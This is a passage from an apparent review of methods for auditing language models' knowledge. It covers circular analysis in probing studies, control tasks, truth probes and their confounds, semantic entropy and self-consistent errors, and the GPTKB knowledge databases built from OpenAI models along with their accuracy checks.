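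Statisticians call this sort of procedure circular analysis, or double dipping. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, define it as using the same data first to choose what to test and then to test it. In their example, researchers find no overall change in how fast a population of neurons fires after some manipulation. The researchers then divide the neurons by their initial activity and find a significant difference between the groups. Chance alone can produce this, since a neuron that happened to be quiet in the first measurement will tend to be more active in the second.

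Researchers often test a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it, without noticing. According to *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, they may alternate between plotting data and testing it for months, until they lose track of which came first. Dunn and Eida, by contrast, built their false hypothesis on purpose and explained how. The circularity is part of their argument about methods. A linguist who noticed a pattern in a model's embeddings, made up a theory to fit it and tested the theory on the same embeddings would get an excellent score even though the theory was wrong.

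In both experiments the two groups came from the model's own outputs or activations, so the results don't show that the method could confirm any analysis. A linguist's mistaken theory normally doesn't come from the model, and it may not match a direction in which the embeddings vary. If Dunn and Eida had divided each set by tossing a coin, the classifier would probably have scored around 0.5 on the test sentences. How often a linguist's own false theories would pass is still unknown.

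### Control tasks

Researchers who use probes have a standard check against misleading scores, but it deals with a different problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the model's activations. Their main example was labelling words with parts of speech, such as noun or verb, using 45 labels. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed in all contexts, so that "dog" might always have label 17. No rule of English connects "dog" with 17, so a probe can only succeed by memorising the label for each word. They then defined

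selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on activations from ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real labels, but the network could memorise almost any labelling. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

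*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, still presents control tasks as the baseline for judging a probe, but they have limits. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that looked highly selective by other measures scored 74.48% on random labels. The paper attributes this to the activations, which identify each word and so contain the information needed for the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers another measure, based on how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations.

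Neither check would have exposed the invented splits, because both test whether the probe is too powerful, and the problem here is the labels. Each of the 100 sentences appears only once, so a classifier that memorised random labels for the training sentences would still score about 0.5 on the test sentences. The invented splits scored 0.93 to 0.99, so they would look highly selective. They would probably also be compact to encode, since a single flat boundary describes them.

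A better control would repeat the whole procedure, including k-means, on data that can't contain a hidden construction. For example, a researcher could generate 100 artificial points from a single cloud whose spread in each direction matches that of the real embeddings. If the classifier also scored 0.97 on those points, the original score would not be evidence of two constructions.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to design a control that tests a specific alternative explanation. Its probes predict whether an internal state taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when patched in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the success labels among states at the same position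 and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes outperformed the controls in all 50 cases at the layers the study focused on. A similar control for Dunn and Eida's experiment could shuffle labels among sentences of similar length or from similar sources.

### What evidence of a false construction would look like

A construction pairs a form with a meaning, but both experiments tested only whether a model grouped sentences together. To show that a model had learned a false construction, a researcher would also need to show that it interprets the two groups differently. Dunn and Eida acknowledge in a footnote that some earlier studies added an inference test to the identification test, and that only the identification test would have given a false positive. Their warning therefore applies mainly to studies that rely on grouping or classification alone.

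Oba and Sugawara (2026), in *CxMP*, test meaning directly. For instance, they give a model "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" and compare two claims, that helping Emma is harder and that helping Lisa is harder. The model should find the first more plausible. Their benchmark has about 43,000 such pairs. GPT-5 got most constructions right, while open models with 70 billion parameters still struggled with some. But all nine construction types come from the existing literature, so the benchmark, like earlier tests, misses any construction the literature doesn't describe. To write such a pair for a false construction, a researcher would need to know what the model takes the construction to mean, but Dunn and Eida couldn't find any rule behind the groups.

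The experiments also didn't test whether the model uses the distinction. A classifier can recover information from activations that has no effect on what the model writes. If Pythia had learned that "bought a gatehouse" and "bought a postcard" were different constructions, it should predict different continuations for them, and that difference should carry over to new sentences with other words. GPT-4's sorting was meant to reveal explicit knowledge of grammar, and Pythia's embeddings were meant to reveal implicit knowledge. Because the experiments didn't test either model in both ways, they can't show whether the two kinds of knowledge agree within a single model.

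Dunn and Eida judged the splits to be false using the kind of introspection they themselves criticise, which weakens that judgement. They read the sentences after the groups had formed and found no difference, but they don't report asking other speakers or linguists who hadn't seen the groups. They do take seriously the possibility that a model has learned a pattern that linguists missed.

The linguists point out that a pattern that looks like an error may be correct in another dialect. They extend this point to registers (kinds of language, such as conversation or legal writing) and to individual speakers, who know a construction more firmly the more often they have encountered it. An auditor would have to decide whose English the model should match before calling a pattern an error.

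Register could also have affected the splits themselves. Judging by the printed examples, the 500 sentences seem to include software instructions, fiction, emails and encyclopedia entries, and a model's embeddings may well separate these kinds of text. Register can't be the full explanation, because both groups of transitive sentences contain one that reads like a software manual. An easy check would be to draw all the sentences from one source.

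As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiments or a reply to them. Both models are several years old. Dunn and Eida recommend that future studies map a model's grammar without starting from any linguist's analysis, both question the model and measure its activations, and account for dialect and register. Repeating the sorting experiment would be cheap. With 20 sentences instead of 100, each pair would appear together in about eight of 100 prompts, and a comparison with random sorting would show whether GPT-4 or a newer model was sorting consistently at all.

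## Can truth probes and uncertainty measures pick out false beliefs?

Dunn and Eida had no reference list for checking which of a model's grammatical patterns were false. Factual beliefs are easier to check because an auditor can look up a birthday or a capital city. But nobody can look up everything, so a tool that identifies suspect claims first would help. Truth probes, which read a model's activations, and uncertainty measures, which track how much its answers vary, find many wrong answers, but a false belief that the model holds firmly tends to give the same readings as knowledge.

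### What a truth probe reads

A probe's only input is the model's activations. Suppose a model's training text always wrongly gave Adam Kalai's birthday as 15 June, and the model learned this as firmly as any other date. When the model processes "Adam Kalai was born on 15 June", its activations can't reflect his real birthday, because the model never learned it. A probe that works well on other statements will probably give this one a high score for the same reason it gives one to "Madrid is the capital of Spain". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) accordingly describes a trained probe as a way to tell whether a model believes a new statement.

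The activations might still contain a clue that the belief is false. The training data may have included two conflicting dates, or the model may often make mistakes on the subject. A probe trained on many of the model's errors could learn to use such clues, even though the model has no better answer stored.

### Has the probe erred, or the model?

When a probe gives a high score to a statement that the auditor knows is false, either the model treats the statement as true or the probe is wrong about the model. This is an identification problem, because the score alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

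The labels on the probe's training statements do little to show whether it tracks the truth or what the model treats as true, because the model is right about most of the statements. If the model were wrong about 5% of Azaria and Mitchell's 6,084 statements, only about 300 would help distinguish the two, and a probe that perfectly tracked what the model treats as true would still appear 95% accurate.

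*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) analyses an exact case of this problem, where truth is confused with the answer prescribed for a model. In the original training contexts, each determined the other, so no probe fitted to those contexts could separate them. Adding labelled examples from a different context broke the link, and a probe then recovered the truth perfectly from the main model's last layer. An auditor can't easily do the same, because it would take examples of false statements that the model treats as true, and those are what the auditor is trying to find. Researchers can create some by planting false beliefs, as a later section describes.

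In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected wrong answers that the model endorsed and right answers that it rejected. When the model's judgement was confident, readouts derived from answers labelled right or wrong often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. This happened in both mathematics and factual recall, and it persisted after Lu controlled for the length and probability of the answers. This is good evidence that these readouts often follow what the model takes to be true.

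A probe might also track something other than belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies truth probes to claims that people believed in earlier eras, and warns that the probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. Many false statements sound plausible, so an auditor could mistake plausibility for belief.

One way to test a probe's reading is to change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently. Yang and Jia trained their probes on 2,400 questions from three trivia and science datasets, half paired with right answers and half with wrong ones. As mentioned earlier, these probes couldn't tell the models' own right answers from their wrong ones. They were much better at predicting whether a model would go on to retract its answer. Next, the researchers computed a direction from the same training questions,

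v = (average h after right answers) − (average h after wrong answers)

where h is the list of activations at the answer's last token. Subtracting a multiple of v from the activations after a new answer made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, and adding it reduced retractions to nearly zero. The direction therefore affects whether a model stands by what it has written, which makes it more likely that a high reading for a false answer reflects the model's own state.

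However, that state may be only a momentary belief, like the one about Hillary Clinton's birthplace. To rule this out, the auditor should check whether the reading stays high when the claim is reworded and when the model has to use the claim for something else.

A second probe trained on different data could also help. If both probes give the statement a high score, a quirk of one training set is a less likely explanation. But methods for reading a model's knowledge often disagree, as Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) found in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* They compared six ways of deciding whether a model knows an answer, including the answer's probability, the model's stated confidence, and a classifier trained on its activations. They tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two benchmarks, MMLU (academic subjects) and HellaSwag (everyday situations).

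The researchers repeated each method after small changes to the prompt, such as shuffling the answer options. They measured how much the sets of accepted and rejected questions overlapped with the original sets, with 1 meaning no change. After shuffling, the activation classifier's overlap on MMLU was 0.60 for Mistral-7B, 0.66 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.36 for OLMo-2-7B. When they compared different methods on the same prompts, one pair agreed on only 7% of HellaSwag questions.

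Agreement of 7% may mostly reflect where each method sets its threshold for accepting a question. If one method accepted 97% of questions and another accepted 4%, they would agree on about 7% even if their decisions were unrelated. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low agreement to very different rejection rates. For an audit, it would be more useful to know whether the methods rank the questions in a similar order.

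A method could also look stable while the model's answers changed. Adding one worked example to the prompt barely changed which questions the answer-probability method accepted for Mistral-7B (an overlap of 0.97). But of the questions accepted both with and without the example, the model gave two different answers to 32%, even though the method counted it as knowing the answer each time.

### Searching for truth without labels

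In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find a model's knowledge without labelling any statements as true or false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe gives the texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. The researchers adjust the probe to minimise the sum, over all questions, of

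[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than knowledge to fit this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero for every question, although h has nothing to do with truth.

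This proves that such probes can exist, but not that the search finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts asking whether a film review was positive. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, the method's accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to detect her opinion. The researchers concluded that the method finds whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

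Even if the method had worked, it wouldn't have identified false beliefs, because it would have classed all of the model's beliefs as true. An auditor would still have had to check the results against an outside record.

### Right answers that a model doesn't give

Probes have had more success with a different kind of error, in which a model stores the right answer but gives a wrong one. Earlier evidence for this was modest. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with direct questions on two older models. Probing GPT-J instead of questioning it raised accuracy from 50.4% to 71.0% on one set of factual claims, but only from 61.8% to 62.5% on a set of general yes-or-no questions. When the probe and the model's answer disagreed, one of them was usually uncertain. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning their confidence more closely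 matched how often they were right.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set a stricter test. For each question, they paired every right answer with every plausible wrong one and gave each answer a score S. They then defined

K = (pairs in which S is higher for the right answer) / (all pairs)

They calculated K with a probe's scores and again with scores that use only the model's outputs, such as the probability that the model produces the answer, or that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. If the probe's K is clearly higher than any output-based K, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

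The researchers asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label a musician records for and who wrote a book. They sampled 1,000 answers per question, had another language model mark them, and added the reference answer if it wasn't among them. The probe's K was higher than that of the output-based scores in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average relative advantage over the best output-based score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

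One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma answered "BMW" with a probability of 0.76, and "Volvo Buses" appeared in none of its 1,000 sampled answers. Ranking six candidate answers by output probability gave K = 3/8. The probe ranked both right answers ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") above all four wrong ones, for K = 1. An auditor who only asked the question could easily have taken the answer "BMW" as evidence of a false belief.

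The probe's highest score in this example was only 0.465, so a classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected all six answers. A good ranking can show that the model favours the right answer internally, but not that the model treats that answer as true.

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. The probe still ranked the reference answer first in some of these cases (9% of all questions), but in most it ranked a wrong answer first. Those cases could include false beliefs as well as ignorance, and K doesn't separate the two.

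Some knowledge that seems hidden is visible without a probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether the conclusions of 1,200 logic problems followed from their premises. Half the conclusions were valid, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe scored an AUROC of 0.96, meaning it ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time (chance is 50%).

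The model's output contained most of the same information. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the model's score for "NO" from its score for "YES". The difference was usually larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89. But it was above zero for all 1,200 problems, so the model always answered "YES". Moving the cutoff raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output shrank to about 0.01.

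Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output. Their finding about cutoffs can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' 40% gap, though, because K depends only on the ranking of answers, which doesn't change when a cutoff moves. A bigger concern may be their finding that, when models wrote their own conclusions, ten surface features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty can't account for their result, but their probe might still have responded partly to an answer's phrasing.

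In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) studied errors in text that a model had just read. They inserted a wrong intermediate result into multi-step arithmetic problems and compared the model's activations with those for clean versions. In five model setups, probes detected the inserted errors with an AUROC above 0.98. The models' stated confidence was much less useful. It was nearly always very high or very low, and the error rate was about the same in both cases.

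The same probes couldn't predict whether an inserted error would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53. When the researchers had the model redo the corrupted step, the probe flagged an error much less often, but the answers were no more accurate, which suggests that the signal the probe detected didn't cause the mistakes. The inserted errors also contradicted calculations that the models could presumably do, so detecting them is different from detecting a falsehood that a model has learned.

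The recent probe studies all used small open models, but larger commercial models also give wrong answers when they have the right knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. Across 2,925 questions, error rates for GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many cases, the model had the relevant facts right when asked about them separately. An auditor without access to activations can therefore catch some of these errors by asking about each fact on its own.

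### Measuring how much answers vary

Uncertainty measures look for answers that the model isn't sure of. In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed one called semantic entropy. A researcher samples several answers to the same question and groups those with the same meaning, so that "3 July" and "July 3rd" count as one answer. In the simplest version, pᵢ is the share of samples in group i, and

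H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose a model gives Kalai's birthday as 3 July in five out of ten samples, 15 June in three and 1 January in two. Then the entropy is H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. Ten different dates would give 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples. From either score, an auditor could tell that the model is probably guessing.

If the model answers "15 June" all ten times, there is one group with p = 1. Since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is zero, the same as if the model had answered "Madrid" ten times when asked for the capital of Spain. A self-consistent error always scores zero on the samples that define it, because they all mean the same thing, so a model's firmest false beliefs get the semantic entropy score that indicates the least uncertainty.

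### Detecting errors that repeat

Tan and colleagues measured how much this matters by testing four kinds of detector on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. One set of tests mixed right answers with inconsistent errors, and the other mixed them with the same number of self-consistent errors. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the models and datasets.

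| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained and tested on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on one dataset and tested on the other | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

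Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors better than the other methods that need no training, but it detected self-consistent errors no better than guessing, and sometimes worse. If the formula gives every self-consistent error a score of zero, a right answer can only tie with the errors or score higher, which makes it look more suspicious, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. The few results slightly above 0.5 could come from fresh samples or from mistakes in grouping the answers.

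The probes did better than one might expect if the model represents false beliefs as true. Tan and colleagues didn't reword the questions, so some of the self-consistent errors may not have been stable beliefs, and the model may have stored the right answer. They also trained the probes on labelled self-consistent errors, so the probes could have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. The probes did worse on a different dataset, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

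An AUROC of about 0.8 would still leave an auditor with many false alarms. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 answers are self-consistent errors, and the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. With a cutoff that catches 25 of the errors and misses the other 25, the probe would also flag about 111 right answers, so fewer than one in five flagged answers would be wrong. That is still much better than checking answers at random, where one in 20 would be wrong.

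The problem may be worse in larger models, because inconsistent errors became rarer with size and self-consistent ones didn't, so the self-consistent share grew. For example, suppose a small model made 300 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones, and a larger model made 50 and 100. The self-consistent share would rise from 25% to 67%, and a detector that worked only on inconsistent errors would miss most of the larger model's mistakes.

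Tan and colleagues' remedy is to bring in a second model. They feed it the question and the first model's answer, train a probe on the second model's activations, and combine the two probes' error scores:

combined score = (1 − λ) · (first model's probe) + λ · (second model's probe)

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is chosen by trying values on separate validation data. A second model can help because different models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to 0.81–0.93 when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, and to 0.79–0.88 when they were trained and tested on different datasets.

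Part of the improvement probably comes from using a second model that knows more. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the science answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the best λ was 1, which ignores the smaller model's activations. The AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.87. Smaller second models also helped, though by less, so greater knowledge can't explain all of the improvement. But if both models have learned the same falsehood, the second probe is likely to miss it too.

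## Can a model's factual beliefs be written out and checked?

A probe or an uncertainty measure can only assess a claim that someone has already written down. Knowledge materialization attempts to write out a model's beliefs as a list that an auditor can sample and check. A program asks a model about one entity (a person, place, organisation or work), then about every entity mentioned in the answer, and stores the answers in a database. The model's answers determine the topics, so the method largely avoids availability bias. Researchers have built three large databases this way from OpenAI models, and all three contain a great many false entries. Estimates of how many depend heavily on who or what checks them, and a false entry may be a guess rather than a belief.

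### From one engineer to 101 million facts

Hu and colleagues built the first of these databases, GPTKB, from GPT-4o-mini. They started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush, asking the model for facts about him as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT). They told the model in the prompt that a very popular subject might have 50 to 100 facts or more, and a less popular one only 5 or 10. Without those numbers, the model's lists for famous and obscure subjects were too similar in length. They also told it to return an empty list if it didn't know the subject.

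Some of the objects in these triples, such as MIT or Bush's birthplace of Everett, Massachusetts, are named entities that the program can query next. Others are dates, numbers or descriptive phrases. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini itself to separate the two, because existing software struggled with short labels without a surrounding sentence. In early attempts, the program had ended up collecting translations and facts about words.

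The program put each new entity in a queue and asked about all the entities one step from Bush before moving on to those two steps away. It reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. Hu and colleagues stopped it after ten layers. By then it had asked about 5.8 million entities and received facts about 2.9 million of them, for a total of 101 million triples. This took 27 hours and cost about $3,500 in fees to OpenAI, including trial runs.

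### Merging duplicates

The raw output contained 788,000 names for relations, many of them obvious duplicates such as "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf". To merge them, Hu and colleagues compared each relation r with all the more common ones, using embeddings of their names, and found the most similar. They merged r into that relation if the similarity was above

threshold = 1.4 · log(uses of r) / log(uses of the most common relation)

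with the threshold never allowed below 0.75 or above 0.95. If the most common relation has 3 million uses, any relation with fewer than about 3,000 uses gets the lowest threshold, and any with more than about 25,000 gets the highest. Rare relations therefore merge more easily. This left 567,000 relations. The researchers also merged entries for people who had the same date of birth, similar names and at least 30% of their triples in common.

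Merging can introduce errors that the model never made. In the second database, the program merged "founder" with "founder of", so a company could appear as the founder of a person. An auditor who finds a false triple should check the model's original answer before attributing the error to the model.

### Checking a sample against the web

Hu and colleagues couldn't check 101 million triples, so they took a sample of 1,000. For each triple, they searched the web for its subject and object, gave the top five snippets to another language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and asked it to judge the triple from the snippets alone. A triple was "true" if the snippets supported it, "plausible" if they were consistent with it but didn't confirm it, "implausible" if they made it unlikely, and "false" if they contradicted it.

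The judge labelled 31% of the triples true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false. Because so many were labelled only "plausible", the sample's accuracy could be anywhere from 31%, if none of those triples are correct, to 92%, if all of them are.

A similar check found web evidence for 74% of the entities and none for 17%. Some of the entities without evidence were fictional characters that GPT-4o-mini seems to have made up by continuing a series, such as Officer K.I.T.T. XV and Officer K.I.T.T. XVI.

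### Three databases

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the process with GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, in *GPTKB v1.5*. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) changed the method for GPTKB 2.0, described in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*. They used GPT-5.1 to list facts and the cheaper GPT-5-mini to sort them.

| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
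|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost | about $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Automatic check of 1,000 triples | 31% true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible, 7% false | 75.5% true, 5% plausible, 19.5% false | 92.8% true, 5.5% plausible, 1.2% implausible, 0.5% false |
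| Human check | none reported | 75% correct, 14% incorrect (100 triples) | 94.5% true, 2.5% plausible, 1% implausible, 2% false (200 triples) |

Version 2.0 mainly changed how the program identifies entities. Earlier versions relied on names, so the city of Munich and the 2005 film *Munich* could end up as one entity. In version 2.0, each entity has its own identifier and a one-sentence description written by the model. When a new name comes up, the program retrieves the five most similar entities from the database and uses GPT-5-mini to check whether the new one matches any of them. The program also includes the description in its prompts for facts, to make clear which Munich is meant.

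This prevented some large mistakes. A version of the database that relied on names alone listed 365 entities as eurozone members. Version 2.0 listed 30, still more than the real 21, partly because the database doesn't cleanly separate countries from their governments. But mistaken merges still happen. GPT-5.1 listed Eleonora Gonzaga, the mother of the Renaissance duke Guidobaldo II della Rovere, as an influence on him, but the program linked her name to a Holy Roman Empress who lived a century later.

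### Why the accuracy figures don't form a trend

The share of triples labelled true rose from 31% to about 93% across the three databases, but the models, the methods and the judges all changed, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models became much more accurate. The share labelled false went from 7% to 19.5% and then to 0.5%, and it's hard to see how progress in the models could explain that.

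The share of triples confirmed depends on the model. Hu and colleagues compared three models on about 20,000 entities each, and their automatic check confirmed 38% of triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o. The first database might have scored much better if they could have afforded to build it with GPT-4o, which they estimated would cost about $825,000.

But the automatic judge matters at least as much. In *GPTKB 2.0*, a companion paper by Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), the share of triples labelled true fell from 92.8% to 80% when the judge no longer saw a description of each triple's subject, and the share labelled false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%. Descriptions help because a triple about "John Martin" is hard to check without knowing which John Martin it means. However, the model wrote the descriptions, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions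 could bias the judge.

They also gave three other language models the task without descriptions. The last column below shows each judge's result applied to all 38.4 million triples.

| Judge of GPTKB 2.0 | True | False | Implied number of false triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, with descriptions | 94.5% | 2.0% | 770,000 |
| Main automatic judge, with descriptions | 92.8% | 0.5% | 190,000 |
| Automatic judge, without descriptions | 80.0% | 7.7% | 3.0 million |
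| Llama 4 Scout, without descriptions | 79.9% | 19.9% | 7.6 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7, without descriptions | 76.2% | 1.7% | 650,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without descriptions | 83.9% | 1.4% | 540,000 |

Llama 4 Scout used a fixed search query for every triple, while Claude and Gemini could write their own. Llama labelled no triples "plausible", so it apparently counted many unconfirmed claims as false. Its figure of 19.9% is almost the same as the 19.5% for version 1.5, which also came from a Llama judge, so the two databases look much alike when the judges are similar.

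Some of the improvement is probably real. In a pilot for version 2.0, people who saw no descriptions rated 83.5% of GPT-5.1's triples true, compared with 75% in the human check of version 1.5. The samples had only 200 and 100 triples, so part of that gap could be chance. People also don't always agree. Two of the researchers independently judged 100 triples from version 2.0 and gave the same label to 90. One triple labelled false gave unemployment as the main subject of *The Theory of Wages*, a book on how labour markets set wages, but another reader might have called that plausible.

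### How many are wrong, and which ones?

Even with a perfect judge, a sample of 200 triples is too small to estimate the error rate precisely. The human judge found 4 false triples, or 2%, which scales up to about 770,000 in the whole database. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 5%, or from roughly 210,000 to 1.9 million false triples. Checking 2,000 triples and finding 40 false ones would have narrowed the interval to between 1.4% and 2.7%.

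A larger sample would give a better estimate of how many triples are false, but it would identify only the false ones it included. The sample of 200 revealed four. If 2% of all the triples are false, an auditor who picks them at random has to check 50 on average to find each further error. At one minute per triple, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 320 years to check the whole database.

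An auditor could instead run an automatic judge on every triple, but which triples were flagged as possibly false would depend on the judge. Gemini would flag about 540,000 and Llama about 7.6 million. Probes could help decide which triples to check first, but OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to the activations of the audited models.

The errors found so far suggest where to look. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) analysed version 1.5 in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (first titled *Mining the Mind*). They read random triples until they had 50 they couldn't verify. In 32 of these, the subject was real but the object was wrong, though usually closely related to the right answer. For example, the database lists William McKinley, later the US president, as the representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, when he had represented the 17th. In 9, the subject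 was obscure, ambiguous or non-existent. The other 9 had a strange relation, probably because of faulty merging, so nearly a fifth of the apparent errors may not have come from GPT-4.1.

Ghosh and colleagues also broke the automatic results down by subject. The share of false triples was 17.5% for locations, 19.3% for persons, 24.1% for sports and 27.3% for politics. They suggest that the model mirrors polarised political debate, which seems like a lot to conclude from these numbers. The politics sample may have been as small as 11 triples, because 8 true and 3 false would give the reported 72.7% true, 27.3% false and nothing in between.

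They contrast the database's overall accuracy of 75% with GPT-4.1's score of 90.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of standard academic subjects. The gap fits the argument that benchmarks can overstate what a model gets right, but the two figures measure different tasks. For GPTKB, the model was prompted to list as many facts as it could about entities that may be very obscure.

### Conflicts inside the database

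Some problems are visible from the database alone. If A is married to B, then B is married to A, but only 8,000 of the 318,000 spouse triples in the first GPTKB appear in both directions. Similarly, only 6,000 of the 61,000 triples that name a parent company have a matching triple that names the subsidiary.

A triple may be missing only because the model didn't mention the fact when asked, so its absence doesn't show a false belief. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by taking 100 spouse triples from version 1.5 that had no reverse counterpart and asking GPT-4.1 for the missing half. It gave the expected name for 9, gave no answer for 13, and made up an answer for the other 78. So the model's failure to list facts it knows explains only a small part of the gap. Other researchers have found that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A", which may explain much of the rest.

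These 78 answers are more useful to an auditor than the missing triples. If the model names B as A's spouse but C as B's spouse, and B married only once, at least one of the two claims is wrong, though the conflict doesn't show which.

The first GPTKB lists the River Elbe under five names, including "Elbe", "Elbe River" and "The Elbe River". Three of the entries give its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km. Published river lengths often differ slightly, so the model may have learned both figures from its training text. In that case, the model has no single belief about the length, and its answer depends on how someone writes the river's name.

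Other apparent conflicts arise because two things share a name. In more than 4,000 of version 1.5's triples about family relations, one relative is a fictional character and the other is a real person. For example, GPT-4.1 named Eliza Hamilton as the wife of the character Alexander Hamilton in the musical *Hamilton*. When the program later asked about Eliza Hamilton by name alone, the model described the historical woman, which was also correct.

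Checks like these find claims that can't all be true, but they miss errors that are consistent with everything else in the database. For example, the entry for Vannevar Bush gets the number of his children wrong by one, and there may be no other entry that contradicts it.

### Does a second run give the same list?

If these triples are beliefs, the model should give roughly the same ones when asked again. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. Most answers clustered around either 21 or 38 triples. The 52 answers in the shorter cluster contained 79 different triples, and an average triple appeared in only 14 of those answers. Some triples were the same fact in different words, so the real agreement was higher.

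Building a whole database repeatedly would be expensive, so Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, built small ones on ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the German stock index DAX 40. They ran each topic ten times with GPT-4.1-mini, using the setting meant to minimise randomness. All 30 runs ended on their own when the model produced no new entities. Ancient Babylon produced about 1,670 entities per run, with little variation.

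The contents varied more than the size. The researchers compared the sets of entities from two runs, A and B, with a measure called Jaccard similarity:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

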